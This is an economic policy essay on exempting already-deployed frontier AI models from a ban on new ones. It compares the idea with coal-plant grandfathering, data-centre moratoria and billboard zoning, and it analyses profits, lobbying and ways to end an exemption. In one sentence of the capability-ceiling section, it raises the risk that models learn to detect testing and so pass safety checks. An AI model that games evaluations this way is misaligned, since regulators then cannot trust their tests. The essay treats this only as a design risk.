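The owner of an exempt model can charge more under a ban only if customers have no better alternative. In late 2026 they had several good ones, because rival companies sold models of nearly equal ability and the best model changed every few weeks. A ban would stop new models from taking the lead, but many of the existing alternatives would stay on the market.

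### The market in late 2026

Three US companies own the strongest models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on November 17, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scores 61, according to a Google slide that the software developer Willison describes.

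The lead in AI has changed hands often. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on September 9, and Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on September 22. On October 28, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google had overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI, though only selected users could try its model. By mid-November Anthropic was ahead again. Google's rise was especially hard to foresee. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) placed Google's best model tenth in early September, and SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* had put Google's chances of ever leading again at zero.

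AI models rarely stay in the lead for long. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 topped its capability index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The main low-cost competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run because their developers publish the weights. Many of the best are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long ago the best proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

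The gap in points depends heavily on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index in October, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind. The new version relies more on questions that developers have never seen, so the old one may have overstated the abilities of models tuned to public tests.

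### How a ban could raise profits

A ban would keep the leading models from becoming obsolete. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, and ten weeks later, in November, the company's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. If a ban had begun during those ten weeks, customers who needed that level of ability would have had to keep paying for Astra or one of its exempt rivals. OpenAI could still have made Astra cheaper to run, but it would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

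A ban would also shift demand to the exempt models, because customers could not buy the next generation. OpenAI already has some power over its prices. According to Artificial Analysis, it charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more capable and cost 20 percent less. If OpenAI cut the price to sell a better model in competition with new rivals, a ban would have prevented the cut.

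The exempt companies would also save money on developing new models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $51.4 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese business report. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such investments, was minus $9.1 billion. Much of the investment serves existing products and cloud customers and would still be needed under a ban. But if Alphabet could have cancelled 25% of the $51.4 billion, its free cash flow would have been about $3.8 billion.

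Each company has to spend heavily to keep up with the others, and a ban would let them all stop at once. This saving doesn't depend on higher prices, so it is not a scarcity rent. Power companies had no equivalent gain, since the exemption for old plants never freed them from an expensive race to build new ones.

A ban could make computing capacity either more plentiful or scarcer for the leading AI companies. A ban on training would free the chips they now use to train new models, which would make it cheaper to serve customers. A ban on new data centres, such as the Sanders moratorium, would make existing capacity scarce. Much of the extra profit from that scarcity would go to the owners of the centres, and an AI company that leased its computers might have to pay more. Better software would make the existing centres even more valuable. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*,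 cite an estimate that a model equivalent to GPT-2, which originally cost about $43,000 to train, can now be trained for about $73.

### What would hold profits down

An exemption for every deployed model would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing with each other, and with Meta and others not far behind. Customers can already save a lot by accepting a slightly weaker model. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and cost about an eighth as much per task. If companies had spare chips, each could win customers by cutting its price. Ryan's simulated cement market had at most four producers, and higher entry costs raised prices there by only 1.4 percent. A complete ban on entry would be a much stronger barrier, but his result suggests that a few incumbents can't necessarily charge whatever they like.

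Open-weight models would limit the price of routine work. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index and cost 18 percent as much per task. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the best open models can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth. They report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

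Leading AI companies have more room to earn rents on the hardest work. On a test of scientific research tasks in October, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and the best open-weight model scored 13 percent. A pharmaceutical company that relies on GPT-6 Astra could not easily switch to the open-weight model, though a company that uses AI to sort invoices probably could.

Foreign suppliers matter most if the ban is national. If Chinese developers continued at their recent pace, they would match the exempt US models in roughly three to seven months and then overtake them. The US companies would keep their exempt models but lose customers, at least abroad. An international ban would preserve the US lead. A government could get a similar result at home by forbidding companies to host foreign models, although it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

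Specialised tools would take some business too. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released a finance model in September. A ban on the most capable general models might allow many such products. They cannot replace a general model in every job, but they give customers another option in the industries they serve best.

A ban could hurt the exempt companies most by slowing their growth. Suppose one of them takes in 100 in the first year and spends 50 on running its models and 60 on developing new ones. Without a ban, revenue and running costs grow by 60 percent a year and development spending by 30 percent. With a ban, revenue and running costs grow by 10 percent a year, and the company spends 10 a year on upgrades and safeguards.

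| Total profit, ignoring interest | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 19 | 248 | 1,099 |
| Ban, prices unchanged | 136 | 255 | 404 |
| Ban, prices 50 percent higher | 301 | 561 | 879 |

The scarcity rent is the difference between the last two rows. Although it is large, the company is still worse off after seven years than it would be without the ban. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that customers buy just as much at the higher price, which makes the ban look better for the company. The result depends mostly on growth. If revenue and running costs grew by only 30 percent a year without a ban, the company would lose money every year, and ending the race would rescue it. An exemption may therefore be worth more to a company that is struggling to keep up than to one that expects to win.

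### Evidence that would settle the question

The forces on each side would leave different traces after a ban took effect.

| Measure | Sign of protected profits | Sign of continued competition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of exempt models | Holds steady or rises while running costs fall | Falls with running costs |
| Open-weight and foreign models | Remain months behind | Catch up and win customers |
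| Computing capacity | Companies ration access | Companies have chips to spare |
| Development spending | Falls sharply | Moves into upgrades and narrow tools |

Price is the most informative of these if it is measured per task rather than per token, because models vary greatly in how many tokens they use. Among the ten highest-scoring models in October, the cost per task varied more than thirteenfold. But high prices alone would prove little, because running a strong model for a long time is expensive, so researchers would also need the companies' running costs.

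Share prices would give a quicker but less specific answer, as they did in Lange and Linn's study of coal boilers. A rise in Alphabet's shares on news of a ban would suggest that investors expected the savings and rents to exceed the lost growth. The shares could also fall despite some rents, if investors expected the rents to be too small to make up for the lost growth.

### Building moratoria in Singapore and Dublin

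Singapore and Ireland have already restricted new data centres while letting existing ones operate. Singapore stopped approving new centres in 2019 and reopened applications in 2022 under tight limits. Ireland's energy regulator and grid operator effectively closed the grid around Dublin to most new data centres from late 2021, though developers with existing connection agreements could still build. These are the closest precedents for a moratorium like the one Sanders proposed.

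Singapore had high rents and very little vacant data centre space when its moratorium ended. This is consistent with a scarcity rent, but demand also surged elsewhere during the pandemic. A fair test would compare the increase in Singapore's rents with the increase in similar Asian cities that had no moratorium. If rents rose 40 percent in Singapore and 25 percent in the other cities, for example, the moratorium might account for about 15 percentage points of the increase. The effect would probably be smaller in Dublin, where developers with agreements could still add supply.

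Operators' profits also need careful interpretation. Tenants often sign leases for several years, so an operator may not benefit from higher rents until long after a moratorium begins. Many operators also work in several countries and may lose growth in one city but gain it in another. During Singapore's pause, developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Leahy and Alfour expect US companies to respond likewise to a national ban by building in countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

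Without these comparisons, the two moratoria are only weak evidence that restrictions on construction enrich incumbents. They are also relevant to only one of the ways an exemption for AI models could raise profits, namely the scarcity of computing capacity.

The question may soon matter in the United States. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that support for a data-centre moratorium was becoming mainstream among House Democrats.

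### Whether safety rules favour incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often say that it protects the companies that already dominate the market. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, makes this case against the framework that Anthropic proposed in June. Anthropic already employs safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. Provos argues that if the law required every serious competitor to do the same, an expense Anthropic had chosen would become a barrier to others. He points to the price difference as a motive, since Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM 5.2 while Anthropic charged $10 for Fable 5.

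The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the rules to developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Their main reason is that thresholds based on a model's training computation go out of date. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a prominent California bill. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold would also start to cover ordinary models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier, so a spending threshold could exempt almost all the others.

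Anthropic's framework covers only developers that have trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Provos objects that this still catches a well-funded newcomer as soon as it threatens the incumbents, perhaps before it has earned anything. He is right, but incumbents above the thresholds must meet the same requirements. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop, so compliance would have to be very expensive or slow to deter a company that could afford to build one.

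A ban that exempted existing models would be a far higher barrier to entry than the rules Provos criticises, because newcomers could not enter at any price, while incumbents would not have to do anything. His argument is therefore stronger against such an exemption than against those rules. Limiting the ban to the largest developers would help small companies only until they had spent enough to compete at the frontier, which is when they could start to push prices down.

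He also argues that rules on US companies cannot control foreign open-weight models. If he is right, those models would keep competing with Anthropic, and the exemption would protect it less than he suggests. His argument is consistent only if the government also restricts foreign models. He expects that to happen if Anthropic succeeds in getting the computation threshold replaced with a test of capability. Anthropic's position on open weights is mixed. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting them. The company replied that it had never advocated banning open weights, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A crackdown could protect Anthropic's prices as well as national security.

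### What the companies' employees have asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause, propose a limit on training or mention exempting existing models. One policy expert who had spoken to many of them told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

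OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it.

Critics quickly accused the signatories of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also records the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The signatories answered that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may be better off if they all slow down but worse off if it does so alone.

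A worried engineer and a profit-seeking executive could both support coordinated limits on AI. If a government made all the companies stop an expensive race, they would save money, and they would also reduce danger if the race was dangerous. Support for limits therefore does not show which motive someone has, and one person may have both.

The signatories' financial interests are also inconclusive. Guggenheim describes many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon-to-be billionaires or decamillionaires. Their wealth depends on their companies' value, which a ban could raise through economic rents and lower spending, or reduce by ending growth. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed when their companies were not in the lead. Freezing the market would have kept those companies behind, but a company that is behind may also have the most to gain from ending the race.

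The timing supports the safety explanation, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only days earlier. Lawmakers with no AI company to protect reacted in similar terms, calling such behaviour a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Specific proposals are better evidence of motive than general support for slowing down. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably seek strict limits on new models and a lasting exemption for its existing ones. Anthropic's framework instead includes the power to restrict models already on sale, which could cost the company revenue from its best products. Provos would answer that Anthropic can accept this risk because the rules are modelled on safety work it already does.

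## Ways to limit or end an exemption

A government that exempts existing AI models could limit the exemption from the start or end it later. Changes in the energy market did more than any rule to close the grandfathered coal plants, so the precedent is not encouraging.

### What closed the coal plants

*The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation* (Linn and McCormack, 2019) modelled 3,500 generating units in the eastern United States to separate the effects of regulation from those of the market. By 2015, natural gas was 30 percent cheaper than forecasters had expected in 2005, electricity use was 20 percent lower, and wind farms produced ten times as much power. In the model, these surprises explain 80 percent of the region's coal plant retirements over the decade and cut coal plants' profits by 89 percent. After accounting for these surprises, the paper found that federal caps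 on nitrogen oxides and the 2012 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions had little effect on closures.

The result depends partly on timing, because a rule cannot close a plant that cheap gas has already made unprofitable. The same rules might have closed more plants if gas had stayed expensive. The study also ends in 2015, the year plants first had to meet the mercury limits. Bumpers, the lawyer on the Revesz and colleagues panel, expected the mercury rule to dramatically affect which plants survived. But he also said that nothing could compete with gas at $3, and he represented about eight of the plants that were closing.

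Regulation has a better record of reducing pollution than of closing plants. Linn and McCormack report that power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 85 percent between 1990 and 2015. Closures contributed, but so did scrubbers and low-sulfur coal at plants that stayed open.

Some states also acted on their own. Varadarajan notes that Texas required exempt power plants to cut nitrogen oxides by 50 percent and sulfur dioxide by 25 percent. That requirement came from a 1999 act, and a 2001 act made other exempt facilities get permits or close. The sulfur cut was modest compared with the federal standard for new coal plants, which had to remove at least 70 percent.

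Gas plants, which need no scrubber, could undercut old coal plants. A ban on new frontier models, by contrast, would block the most obvious competitors to the exempt models. Specialised tools and foreign models might still take some customers from the exempt models, but a government could not count on the market to end the exemption.

### Closures that the government reversed

Even a firm closing date can be overridden. Consumers Energy planned to shut its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on May 31, 2025. Days earlier, the Department of Energy used an emergency power to order the plant to stay available. It has since done the same to other plants, seven in all, six of them coal-fired, according to Kempe in *Trump’s DOE keeps forcing coal plants to stay open. Here’s the latest*.

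Each Department of Energy order lasts about 90 days, and the department keeps renewing them. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists orders for coal units at five plants in Michigan, Indiana, Colorado and Washington that run into December or beyond. A 2011 state law required the Washington unit, at Centralia, to stop burning coal at the end of 2025, but the federal government overrode that deadline.

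A federal appeals court ruled on September 11, 2026, that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by ordering Michigan's Campbell coal plant to stay open (PBS News, 2026, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*). The court wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Two months later, the department issued a seventh order for the plant, and by then the owner had spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

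The department argues that closing reliable plants endangers the power supply and raises prices. POWER magazine (2026) reports that the affected grid operators had not asked for the orders and had identified no risks from these closures when approving them. But an official at NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, told Utility Dive that the orders had helped, especially in the previous winter.

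By April 2026 the orders were keeping about 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity open. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Keeps Coal-Fired Power Generation Alive in Colorado* puts the coal capacity "saved" in 2025 at more than 17 gigawatts, a total that includes plants whose owners changed their plans.

These cases differ from the old fight over the exemption because some of the owners wanted to close their plants. Owners also have less reason to resist the orders if customers bear the cost. The Sierra Club (2026), which campaigns against coal, found that most of the owners under continuous orders had asked to charge ratepayers for their net costs. A government that depended on exempt AI models could likewise order a company to keep running a model it would rather retire.

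### A fixed end date

In October 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced a bill that would have made existing power plants meet New Source Review requirements within ten years and limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides, mercury and carbon dioxide. Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut introduced a similar bill that month. Power companies opposed both, but the bills were introduced in the last weeks of that Congress, so their failure is weak evidence that no deadline could have passed.

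An exemption that ends on a set date is easier to enforce than one that ends when a plant is modified. Huber points out that when an exemption ends with a triggering event, owners can dispute whether the event has happened or avoid it. A set date leaves less to dispute, so owners who want more time have to ask for the date to be changed.

Companies often succeed in getting deadlines postponed. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018) note in *Prospective Grandfathering* that Congress gave industry years of warning before phasing out incandescent light bulbs and switching television to digital broadcasts. Congress then delayed both changes when companies objected, though both eventually happened.

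Owners who expect a delay have less reason to prepare. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2025) estimates from coal plant owners' behaviour how likely those owners thought EPA was to enforce the mercury rule. The perceived chance fell to 43 percent. Suppose an owner would pay 60 to meet a deadline, and would lose 100 if it missed the deadline and the government enforced it. At a 43 percent chance of enforcement, the expected loss from doing nothing is 43, which is less than 60, so the owner waits.

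The economists estimate, however, that settling the question early would have raised owners' profits by $1.39 billion and the cost of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. The likely reason is that uncertainty about the rule led some owners to close plants they would otherwise have kept open.

An end date for AI models would have to be much sooner than Leahy's. His ten years was a third of the 30 years that planners expected a coal plant to last. The seven Anthropic and OpenAI models whose lifetimes appear earlier were available for about 18 months on average. A ten-year exemption would last more than six times as long as that, and one lasting a third of the average would end after six months.

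The end date also needs to leave customers with an alternative. When a coal plant closed, other plants could supply its customers. If a ban on new models were still in force when the exemption ended, customers would lose access to AI as capable as the exempted models, and they would join the companies in asking for an extension. A deadline by which each model must pass a safety standard or leave the market would be easier to defend than one that removed every model on the same day. The government could also tighten the standard in stages, as EPA did when it phased down lead in gasoline in the 1980s.

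### Time to recover the investment

Zoning law has a similar problem with old buildings and signs. When a city bans billboards from a district, it usually has to tolerate existing ones for a while. City planners once expected these exempted uses to disappear on their own, but many prospered because the ban kept out competitors. Some cities therefore began giving owners a fixed period to recover their investment, after which the owners had to end the use without compensation.

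Most US courts accept these periods if they are reasonable, though a few reject them outright. The lengths vary widely. Serkin and Vandenbergh cite cases in which cities gave adult businesses one, five or eight years, while a Pennsylvania court found 90 days too short. Some judges weigh the public benefit against the owner's loss, and others ask whether the owner has had time to recover the investment.

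In a 1954 case, a California court added that the owner "enjoys a monopolistic position" while the period lasts. Varadarajan builds on this to argue that the profits from being exempt are a form of compensation. In 1980 California's highest court accepted a 90-day period for some San Diego billboards, partly because their owners had known for about three years that the signs broke the zoning rules. The US Supreme Court later struck down the ordinance on free-speech grounds without ruling on the period's length.

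Varadarajan proposed applying the same approach to power plants, so that each old plant would have to install the best available controls by a set date or close. Cities had found that large buildings needed 40 to 60 years if the period began when the rule took effect. She would instead count from the original investment, or at least from 1970, which would leave most plants only a few years. She acknowledged the objection that investors expect a profit as well as their money back.

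AI companies could recover the cost of a model much faster. A model that cost $1 billion to train and earns $100 million a month more than it costs to run would pay for itself in 10 months. If a ban raised that margin to $150 million, recovering the cost would take less than 7 months. Under Varadarajan's approach, a model that had already been on sale for a year would need no further protection. The companies would try to count the cost of failed experiments too, arguing that income from successful models has to cover it. Regulators would need access to the companies' accounts to settle the matter.

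Owners can defeat a time limit on an exemption by lobbying, as the billboard industry did. After a 1965 federal law encouraged states to remove signs along highways, states commonly gave owners a fixed period to recover their investment before a sign had to come down. In 1978 the industry persuaded Congress to require cash compensation for removing any sign within 660 feet of an interstate or primary highway, even if the owner had already had time to recover the investment. States and cities then found it much harder to remove signs.

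### Notice before the investment

Serkin and Vandenbergh proposed setting an end date for gas-fired power plants before investors build them. They considered these plants useful for replacing coal but incompatible with climate goals by about 2050, so they proposed that governments adopt a ban immediately but delay its effect until then. Investors could still build gas plants, but they would know how long they had to earn their money back.

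The proposal is mainly a defence against lawsuits. Courts deciding whether a regulation amounts to a taking of private property ask what the owner could reasonably have expected. An owner who built after the announcement could hardly claim to have expected permanent protection. The distant date also reduces the present value of the loss. At 6 percent interest, a loss of $1 billion in 30 years is equivalent to a loss of about $170 million today.

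Discounting would reduce the loss only slightly for AI companies, because the same loss in two years is equivalent to about $890 million today. But most models are on sale for less than two years, so a company that trained a model after the announcement could expect to earn most of its return before the ban applied.

The government would have to prevent a rush to train models before the cutoff. Federal limits on new power plants applied from the day EPA proposed them, which gave owners no time to start building under the old rules. Coal plants take years to plan, but a company could finish a training run in months, so the cutoff for AI should be no later than the day the ban is announced.

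Early notice would also weaken the lobby for an extension. Customers could avoid building essential services around a model they knew would be withdrawn, and no company would yet have a product to defend. But notice cannot bind a later government, as the order for Centralia shows, and it does not address models already on sale.

### One standard for old and new models

The 2012 mercury rule covered old plants as well as new ones. It set limits for coal- and oil-fired plants above 25 megawatts and gave existing plants until 2015 to comply.

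A government could ban AI models of any age that exceed a ceiling on dangerous capabilities or lack minimum safeguards, instead of banning new models. Companies could then still replace older models with safer ones. Competitors could enter the market with models below the ceiling, so incumbents would earn less from the ban.

A common standard also makes it easier to distinguish safety fixes from upgrades, which EPA never managed to do for power plants. Regulators would test the changed model against the ceiling instead of trying to classify the change. A model would pass after getting a better filter but fail if further training gave it a prohibited ability. Developers could still improve a model that was well below the ceiling until it reached that limit.

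The design depends on reliable tests, and a dangerous model might pass if models learn to detect testing. Companies would also lobby over the ceiling, and each would want it just above its own best model. Incumbents would have an advantage because they know the most about what current models can do. Existing models might still need extra time to comply, as in the EU, where older general-purpose models have until August 2027.

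### A charge on the exemption

A government could let existing models stay on sale and tax the extra profit the ban creates. In the earlier power plant example, a complete ban on new plants raises the old plant's initial margin from 20 a year to 70 and delays its closure from year 20 to year 70. A charge of 50 a year would remove the extra profit and move the closure back to year 20.

In the offset markets for air pollution, newcomers paid incumbents, so there is little direct evidence on how charging incumbents would work. For AI, the hardest part would be setting the amount. Officials would have to estimate what a company would have earned without the ban, and the company would have an incentive to claim it would have earned just as much. If the charge were too low, the company would keep some of the extra profit, but setting it too high could force a useful model off the market.

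A tax on each ton of pollution gives a power plant's owner a reason to pollute less. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model as precisely as tons of pollution. A charge on an AI company's revenue or computation would reduce the profit from an exemption without giving the company a reason to make its model safer. It would also give the treasury a reason to keep the exemption.

### Permits that outlast the plant

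The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, compensated owners without rewarding them for keeping their plants open. It put a price on sulfur dioxide by requiring each plant to hold one permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emitted. The program covered the dirtiest plants from 1995 and most others from 2000. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* generally limited the allowances EPA could issue to utilities to 8.90 million tons a year from 2000, a little over half of what coal plants had emitted in 1990.

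EPA gave existing plants most of their allowances free, while new plants generally received none and had to buy them. This was another form of grandfathering, but an owner who closed an old plant after November 15, 1990, generally kept receiving its allowances and could sell them.

Suppose a plant earns revenue R, costs C to run and emits E tons a year. Its owner receives A free allowances, which trade at price p. The advantage of running the plant over closing it is

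(R − C − pE + pA) − pA = R − C − pE

The value of the free allowances, pA, cancels out because the owner receives it whether the plant runs or closes. If the owner lost the allowances by closing the plant, the advantage of running it would be larger by pA.

For example, a plant might earn $4 million a year before sulfur costs, emit 20,000 tons and receive 15,000 free one-ton allowances worth $250 each. If the plant runs, the owner must buy another 5,000 allowances for $1.25 million and makes $2.75 million. If it closes, the owner can sell the free allowances for $3.75 million, which is $1 million more. If closing the plant meant losing the allowances, the owner would keep it open.

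The law creates this incentive on paper, but that does not establish how many owners closed plants because of it. The effect depended on the price of allowances, which was close to zero by 2015. It also depended on state regulators, because the law let them decide whether a utility's shareholders or its customers benefited from selling allowances.

The program preserved some of the incumbents' advantage over newcomers, who had to buy allowances that incumbents received free. But the government could reduce that advantage later, because the law states that an allowance "does not constitute a property right" and that the government may limit or cancel it.

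The closest equivalent for an AI company would be a right to replace an exempt model. Under a simple exemption, a company that withdraws its model during a ban loses its place in the market, so it has a strong reason to keep even a flawed model on sale. If it could release a safer model that was no more capable, it would lose much less by retiring the old one. A company that did not want to build a replacement could sell the right to a competitor.

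A more ambitious version would issue permits for running advanced models, measured in computation, and reduce the total each year. Companies that retired a model would keep its permits. This would copy the sulfur market more closely, but unlike a ton of sulfur dioxide, which is always the same gas, the same amount of computation can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. The three leading AI companies might also refuse to sell permits to a rival, which was less of a risk in the sulfur market because it had many potential sellers.

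Either version would need a rule about what counts as retirement, since a company can bring a retired model back. The government might require the company to delete the weights or keep them somewhere inspectors can check. Free permits should also be based on use before the announcement, so that companies could not increase their share by running their models more.

### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgments based on the coal, zoning and billboard cases, because no government has tried these designs on AI models during a ban.

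| Design | Shortens use of exempt models? | Reduces extra profit from the ban? | Allows safety fixes but not capability gains? | Likely to survive lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Yes, if the date is early and holds | Only once the exemption ends | Needs a separate rule on upgrades | Doubtful, as pressure grows near the date |
| Time to recover costs | Yes, if the period is short | Partly, because higher profits shorten the period | Needs a separate rule on upgrades | Doubtful, as billboard owners won compensation |
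| Advance notice | Only for models trained after the notice | Not for models already on sale | Needs a separate rule on upgrades | More likely, while few people have a stake |
| One standard | Only for models that fail it | Yes, if rivals can enter below the ceiling | Mostly, if tests are reliable | Possibly, but companies will fight over the ceiling |
| Charge | Yes, if it is high enough | Yes | No | Doubtful at first, easier once it raises money |
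| Right to replace | Yes, if a safer model is worth building | No | Yes, for replacements that regulators test | Likely, because incumbents benefit |

A government could combine several of these measures. For example, a right to replace would leave incumbents with their extra profit, but a charge could take some of it away. An early end date would do more good if companies had already begun replacing their models.

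Most of the designs would still need a rule on upgrades while the exemption lasted. The rule could let companies add filters and monitoring freely but require testing before and after any further training. Regulators should compare each new version with the one on sale when the exemption began, not with the previous version. Otherwise, a rule that allowed each update to improve a model by 2 percent would let 20 updates improve it by almost 50 percent.

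### The case for some exemption

Millions of people and many businesses already depend on deployed models. If a ban removed all these models at once, a hospital that used one to summarise patient records might have to return to older methods overnight. A short exemption would give users time to adapt, as long as they believed it would end. The Department of Energy cites the same concern for reliability to justify its coal orders, which show how a government can keep extending a temporary measure.

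An exemption can also make a ban possible. Revesz, a critic of the exemption for coal plants, said at the Revesz and colleagues panel that sparing existing polluters helps win their support or at least weaken their opposition. AI companies and their customers would fight much harder against a law that took away products they already sold and used. If the choice is between a ban with an exemption and no ban, the exemption may be worth accepting, especially if the next generation of models would be far more dangerous than the current one.

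The argument that exemptions help a law pass justifies only as much exemption as passage requires. Owners of old power plants gained a permanent advantage and then spent decades defending it. A legislature could instead offer AI companies a limited exemption in the original law, when they have most to fear from a stricter one, and include an end date. The exemption would then end without a second vote, though a later legislature could extend it.

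Models with published weights need separate treatment. Anyone may have a copy, so an order to withdraw these models would mainly bind people who obey the law. A government could still stop large cloud companies from hosting the most dangerous ones, which would make them harder to use at scale. For the rest, an exemption may only be an admission that the government cannot enforce a ban. But the exemption could not keep a published model at its current ability, since anyone with enough chips could train it further.
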